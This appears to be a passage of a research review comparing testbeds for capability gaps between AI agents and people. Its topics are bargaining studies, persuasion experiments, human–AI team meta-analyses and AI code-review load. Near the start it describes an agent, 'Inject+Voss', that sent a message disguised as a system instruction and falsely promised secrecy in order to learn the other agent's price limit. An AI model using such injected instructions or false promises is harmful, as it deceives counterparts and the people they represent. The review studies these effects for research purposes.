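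An agent called "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Its counterparts often walked away, so it gained little, like the hard bargainer that closes only half its deals. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport but also to use what it learned to get as much value as possible, and it did well at both. An agent can evidently make demanding offers in a friendly tone. This may partly explain the conflict with the book trades, where "tough" and "cooperative" probably affected what the agents would accept as well as how they spoke.

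The overall winner, NegoMate, worked through its goals, priorities and walk-away point before each negotiation. Another successful agent, "Inject+Voss", sent a message that looked like a system instruction. It asked the other agent to list its offers from opening to final, and falsely promised that the answers would stay hidden. An honest reply would reveal the other agent's limit.

These differences came from strategy alone if all the entrants used the same model, but the announcement does not specify whether they did. An experimenter could separate the effects of strategy and model strength by testing a strong and a weak model with each of several strategies and having every combination bargain with every other. This test would also show whether weaker models are easier to trick.

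### What each side knows about the other

Inject+Voss's trick works because a seller benefits from knowing a buyer's limit. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of such information by pairing copies of the same model, so that neither side was more capable. They tested ten models, giving each agent one of three levels of information. At the lowest level, an agent knew only its own costs or values. At the middle level, it also had general information, such as whether a profitable price existed or which goods the other side preferred. At the highest level, it knew the other side's exact figures.

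For sales of one item, the researchers scored the balance of a deal as

4(v − p)(p − c)/(v − c)².

The score equals 1 for an even split and falls to 0 when one side gets everything. It is also 0 when the agents fail to agree. With limits of $10 and $30, a price of $18.63 would score 0.98 and a price of $24.18 would score 0.83.

Exact information often led to more deals but on less even terms. With up to four messages, moving from the middle to the highest information level raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93%, but the average balance of its deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24. With up to six messages, Grok 4.7's agreement rate rose from 80% to 100%, and its average balance fell from 0.89 to 0.17. A score of 0.17 corresponds to one side taking about 96% of the surplus.

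The side that moved first usually had an advantage. When the agents could exchange only two messages, one made an offer and the other had to accept or refuse. A seller who knows that the buyer's limit is $30 can ask for $29.90, leaving the buyer to choose between ten cents and nothing. With exact information, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the surplus when they made the offer and 0.4% when they received it. With only the middle level of information, the figures were 68.8% and 27.4%. Because identical models can reach extremely unequal deals, an unequal result alone doesn't show that one party is more capable. A comparison of two models therefore has to let each go first equally often.

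In a second game, each agent had a stock of one good and preferred the other agent's. The terms of trade could change the total gain as well as its division. In one market, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 with the lowest level of information swapped one unit for one, which produced half the possible gain. With the middle level, they swapped two for two and achieved the full gain. With exact values, the first agent gave up one unit for two. It did better, but it kept a unit that its partner valued more, and the total fell to 75% of the possible gain.

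Averaged over all the markets, GPT-6 Sol achieved 98% of the possible gain with the middle level of information and 91% with exact values. Over the same change, GPT-6 Luna rose from 69% to 79% and Claude Sonnet 5 from 72% to 86%. Luna and Sonnet had been missing good trades, and exact values may have helped them find some. Sol already found nearly all the good trades, and used the extra information to make more counteroffers that raised its own gain but reduced the total. Better information may therefore help weaker bargainers find trades and stronger ones capture gains. However, this is based on only three models, Sol had almost no room to improve on 98%, and the pattern may not hold for others.

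In a third game, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price at the same time. A buyer and seller traded only if the buyer's offer was at least the seller's demand. When all the traders knew each other's limits, sellers tended to ask for more and buyers tended to offer less. Claude Opus 5.5 markets achieved 64% of the possible gain, compared with 95% at the middle level. For Grok 4.7, the gain fell from 97% to 62%. Capable agents can easily end up with no deal when each tries to take almost all of a known surplus.

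A player can also have a stronger bargaining position for reasons unrelated to its model. Wyse and colleagues had copies of GPT-4.1 play on boards where only one player could reach the goal without help. When the players could see each other's chips and routes, the independent player negotiated a net 12.9 points from its partner. When this information was hidden, it got only 5.1, because it could not tell how badly its partner needed help.

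Erdogan and colleagues also paired four models with one another. Full information lowered the gains of all six pairs in the auctions, by 5 to 15 percentage points. In the sales, it helped every pair when the surplus was small, but hurt every pair that included GPT-5.1 when the surplus was large. These figures average over both ways of assigning the roles, so they measure each pair's combined gains but not which model took more.

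It is unclear how Opus got better prices in Project Deal. It may have been better at guessing the other agent's price limit, hiding its own, or arguing for a price. Anthropic could test this by repeating the market with every agent's limit public. If the advantage disappeared, it would have come from guessing or hiding limits. If it remained, Opus was probably better at persuading the other agent or holding out.

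Buyers and sellers have conflicting goals by design, unlike the agents in most of the other testbeds, and these studies directly measure who gains. Researchers can adjust the difference in skill, but they have to infer it from the deals or from tests of other abilities, because no agent can bargain alone. The people whom the agents represent can't easily check how well their agent did, since they see the price but not the better price that another agent might have got. Each side privately knows its own limit, which gives neither a lasting advantage, although an experimenter can tell one side the other's limit. None of the studies separately measures whether one side can predict the other but not the reverse. Influence ranges from friendly talk to messages that trick the other agent. The board game can make the agents depend on each other equally or unequally, while agents in an open market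 can turn to someone else. The studies mostly lack breadth, because the tasks test only how well these general models trade, and neither side can act faster or send in more copies than the other.

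## Which features of a real capability gap each testbed reproduces

The table below rates each kind of study on the eight features of a capability gap. "Reproduced" means that the testbed contains the feature in roughly the form it would take in a large gap. Checkability counts as reproduced only if the weaker party has real trouble verifying the stronger party's choices, so a game that is easy to check is rated "absent". Dependence counts as reproduced only if the task itself makes at least one party need the other, beyond any rule that forces them to share. "Absent" also covers features that the studies did not measure. Deception chess has its own row because it differs so much from the other studies of experts and novices.

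| Testbed | Skill difference | Low checkability | One-sided prediction | Private knowledge | Influence | Dependence | Conflict of goals | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | Partly | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent | Reproduced | Absent | Partly |
| Hanabi | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Reproduced | Absent | Absent |
| Chess engines with weaker partners | Reproduced | Reproduced | Reproduced | Partly | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent |
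| Diplomacy | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Reproduced | Reproduced | Reproduced | Partly |
| Experts and novices with a shared goal | Partly | Partly | Partly | Reproduced | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent |
| Deception chess | Reproduced | Reproduced | Partly | Reproduced | Reproduced | Partly | Reproduced | Absent |
| Language models on shared tasks | Reproduced | Partly | Absent | Partly | Partly | Reproduced | Partly | Partly |
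| Language models in bargaining | Partly | Reproduced | Absent | Partly | Reproduced | Reproduced | Reproduced | Partly |

### Features that never occur together

No testbed fully reproduces the breadth of a real capability gap. Overcooked agents are faster than people, the Diplomacy re-test put several copies of Cicero in one game, and the stronger language models are better at many subjects. A very capable AI system would probably have all three advantages, but no study combines them.

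No testbed combines full one-sided prediction with a conflict of goals. Only the chess engines could predict their partners almost perfectly, and they shared a payoff with those partners. The parties in Diplomacy, deception chess and bargaining had conflicting goals, but no study showed that the stronger party had a comparable advantage in prediction. We therefore can't learn from these experiments how a party would treat a partner whose reactions it could foresee and whose interests differed from its own. The closest case is the look-ahead chess agent, which set traps for the Maia on the opposing team, but that Maia was only an opponent and had nothing to gain from cooperating.

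In many testbeds the agents depend on each other, but this dependence is mostly equal or imposed by the rules. Mohseni's model suggests that the most informative experiment would make one party both more capable and less dependent. Wyse and colleagues varied dependence only between copies of the same model. When they paired models of unequal capability, the two always depended equally on each other.

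Deception chess fully reproduces five features, more than any other testbed, but its evidence comes from two games. The experiments with the most data tend to have simpler designs, partly because a program can play thousands of games without anyone having to recruit three advisers.

### Four premises behind a prediction

Suppose someone concludes from the chess experiments that a far more capable AI system will propose plans that people can't carry out. The argument needs four premises:

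1. The testbed has the relevant feature, in this case a large skill difference.
2. That feature caused the result.
3. The effect persists or grows as the gap widens.
4. The features missing from the testbed would not reverse the result.

A weakness in any of the four premises weakens the whole argument. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

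### Whether the testbed has the feature

Researchers can sometimes confirm directly that two agents differ in skill. Maia, for example, scored no points against Leela. The difference is less certain when a program takes the place of a person. Kulveit and colleagues recommend such substitutes only for early rounds of testing, but most of the evidence about skill-compatibility in chess still comes from these programs.

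A testbed can also allow a feature without containing much of it. Diplomacy players can say anything they like, but Cicero's attempts to persuade people succeeded only about half as often as human players' attempts. Later evidence contradicts the idea that strong AI systems in general are weak persuaders.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. Members of the public rated their agreement with a UK policy on a 100-point scale, exchanged messages with a persuader, then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary people did and 5.6 points more than the winners of a persuasion tournament. They also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points,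 although the debaters had chosen the topics and averaged eight hours of paid preparation.

The different tasks may explain part of the conflict with Cicero's results. In Diplomacy, people usually knew which players were bots, and accepting a bad proposal could make them lose the game. People in the persuasion experiments had no such reason to be suspicious. Those experiments also used AI systems that were several years newer, so nobody can tell from these two studies how much each difference mattered.

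### Whether the feature causes the effect

The best evidence for the second premise comes from experiments that change one feature and keep the others fixed. Hackenburg and colleagues did this for speed and message length. The AI systems normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In a second experiment, they held some AI systems to about 55 words and 92 seconds per message.

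When the AI systems' replies were shortened and delayed, the systems lost their lead over specially coached debaters. They beat the debaters by 4.1 points without these limits and were level with them under the limits (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Much of the AI systems' advantage in influence therefore seems to have come from producing more text in the same time. The experiment changed length and delay together, so it can't separate their effects.

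Most studies of people working with AI systems do not vary the gap like this, so reviewers have to compare across studies. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers. They compared each team with its better member working alone. To put different tasks on one scale, they expressed the difference as an effect size, g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

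On average, the teams did worse than their better member alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). But teams outperformed both members when the person was stronger (g = 0.46), and did worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was stronger (g = −0.54). People made the final decision in over 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI system.

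In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, an AI system was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. On the first, spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people working with the AI system 69%. People could have matched that 69% by using the AI system's answer in a random 78% of cases and their own in the rest. On the second, classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and the teams 90%. Choosing at random between the two answers could not have scored above 81%, so these participants must have had some ability to tell which answer was right.

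The hotel result also fits the confidence-sharing formula from the perception experiments, which predicts that a team will do worse than its better member when the ratio of their sensitivities is below about 41%. Here the ratio is about 20% and the formula predicts a team score of 70%, although one close match could be a coincidence.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation for such losses. They re-examined all 74 papers and found that the typical study gave people one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included feedback. The average effect was 0.12 in conditions with feedback and −0.17 in those without, a difference of 0.34 after rounding and model averaging (95% interval −0.01 to 0.69). When the AI explained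 its answers, the averages were 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without.

The losses may therefore come partly from giving people no chance to learn when the AI system is reliable. But none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that offered it may have differed in other ways. If an AI system were better than every expert, people could get such feedback only where the outcome eventually became clear, such as whether a bridge stayed up.

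### Whether the effect persists as the gap widens

Testbeds support the third premise best when researchers test several gap sizes. Davidson and colleagues did this with language models of three sizes, and Shoresh and Loewenstein did it with successively stronger versions of Leela. A sceptic could reply that a very large gap is different in kind from all of these. A club player can eventually understand an engine's move by playing through the moves that follow, but some plans might depend on ideas that no person could learn.

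A gradual change can also reach an abrupt limit. In Mohseni's model, this happens when the AI becomes too independent for any division to benefit both sides. Experiments with an AI that is still dependent would not show how close that limit is.

The sceptic's point is weaker when researchers know the mechanism behind a result, because they can work out what it implies at larger gaps and test part of that range. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) provides a framework that makes this possible for a person who can overrule an AI system. The framework tracks whether the person, the AI system and the final decision are each right.

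Let a be the AI system's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and o the share of its right answers that the person turns into wrong ones. The team's accuracy is then

a + c(1 − a) − oa.

The team beats the AI system alone only if c(1 − a) > oa, which means that

c/o > a/(1 − a).

If an AI system is right 90% of the time, a person reviewing its answers improves accuracy only if they are more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If the system is right 99% of the time, they have to be more than 99 times as likely. For example, someone who corrects 30% of the errors and spoils 2% of the right answers adds 1.2 percentage points to the first system's accuracy but takes about 1.7 points away from the second's.

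In practice, people may also correct an AI system less when it is much stronger than they are, which Campagner and colleagues call a "dominance trap" in their study of seven clinical cases. They also found that a team can still outperform both of its members when people rely too much on the AI system, provided that the people and the system tend to make errors on different cases. A wide accuracy gap therefore makes a joint gain harder to achieve but doesn't rule it out.

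These calculations apply to decisions with a right answer. In the 2024 review, tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, had a positive average effect (g = 0.19). This effect could be due to chance, but the difference from decision tasks was statistically significant. A person and an AI system can split creative work in many ways, while in most of the decision tasks each made the whole decision.

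More recent evidence suggests that the losses have persisted but does not show that they are growing. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to review 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than their better members (g = −0.35). The second figure is only about one standard error below the earlier −0.23, and it rests on just 171 of the 1,955 results because few studies tested the AI system alone. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the review, and they caution that the agents may have missed or misread studies.

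Some effects may depend little on the model's general capability. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites large experiments from 2025 in which a model's persuasiveness depended mainly on how much factual content its replies contained, and less on the model's size or on tailoring the message to the listener. If so, a much more capable model might be only slightly more persuasive in a single conversation, unless it could supply more facts or better ones.

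### Whether missing features could reverse the result

Some results have held when a missing feature was added, which supports the fourth premise. Most of the AI systems in the 2024 review were built for narrow tasks, while those in the 2026 review were generative models with much broader abilities. In both reviews, the average team did better than people alone and worse than its stronger member.

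The persuasion result also held when people were deciding whether to give away their own money. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a conversation about an unrelated subject. Talking to professional canvassers, recruited from a firm that had raised money for the same charity, raised it by 6.6 pence.

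Both results weakened over time. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect of either kind of conversation on a new decision to donate. In the opinion experiments, the AI systems' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. We can infer little from a single conversation about people who consult an AI system every day, because repeated conversations might maintain the effect or make people more resistant.

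In all the games, the weaker party had time to look at each move, or at least at its result. Conclusions about checkability could be overturned if the stronger party worked too fast for that. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened when the amount of work to check grew quickly. It followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI tools to double the number of pull requests they completed. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before they become part of the product.

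The company reached its target after ten months. The table compares review before and after the increase.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
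| Share reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, about 11 had no human review. After the increase, there were 310, and about 99 had no human review, nine times as many. A person could still check any one change, but the share that people reviewed fell from about 89% to about 68%.

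This did not visibly lower quality. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviewers may have caught many of the errors. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss outages, code that is hard to maintain, and defects that surface later. The study also covers only one company, which had unusually generous access to AI tools, and its developers chose when to start using them.

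Features that a testbed lacks could also make cooperation easier. The chess partners can't talk, so Leela can't explain a difficult plan and Maia can't ask for a simpler one. A future AI system that could explain its plans and simplify them on request might avoid the failure the chess experiments lead us to expect. It would still need a reason to help and a partner who could follow the explanation.

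### Where the evidence conflicts

Studying a stronger player's choices helped the chess grandmasters but did little for the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI system would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which could easily be chance (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). The results probably differ because a grandmaster can use a new idea at human speed, while a debater can't write 300 words in a second.

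Weak language models usually did best with the strongest partner, but people working with stronger AI systems did worse than those systems alone. These results conflict because of the comparisons chosen, not the tasks. In the 2024 review, when the AI system was the stronger party, teams beat people alone by 0.74 but fell short of the AI system alone by 0.54.

The 2024 review found that AI explanations made no significant difference, while the 2026 review linked them to larger gains over people working alone. Newer systems may give more useful explanations, or the later studies may have used tasks suited to explanations. Berger and colleagues' results suggest that feedback also matters, since people who never learn the right answer can't tell a good explanation from a merely convincing one.

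People gave weaker human partners too much weight in the perception experiments but distrusted Cicero even when it was honest about its moves. The tasks explain some of this difference, because Cicero was a rival in a game known for betrayal. They don't explain all of it, since Vaccaro and colleagues cite studies of ordinary decision aids in which people relied on the AI too much and others in which they relied on it too little.

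In Project Deal, people with weaker agents got worse prices, while in the contract study a weaker model exploited a stronger one. The rules explain much of this difference, because agents had a real chance to back out of a deal only in the contract study.
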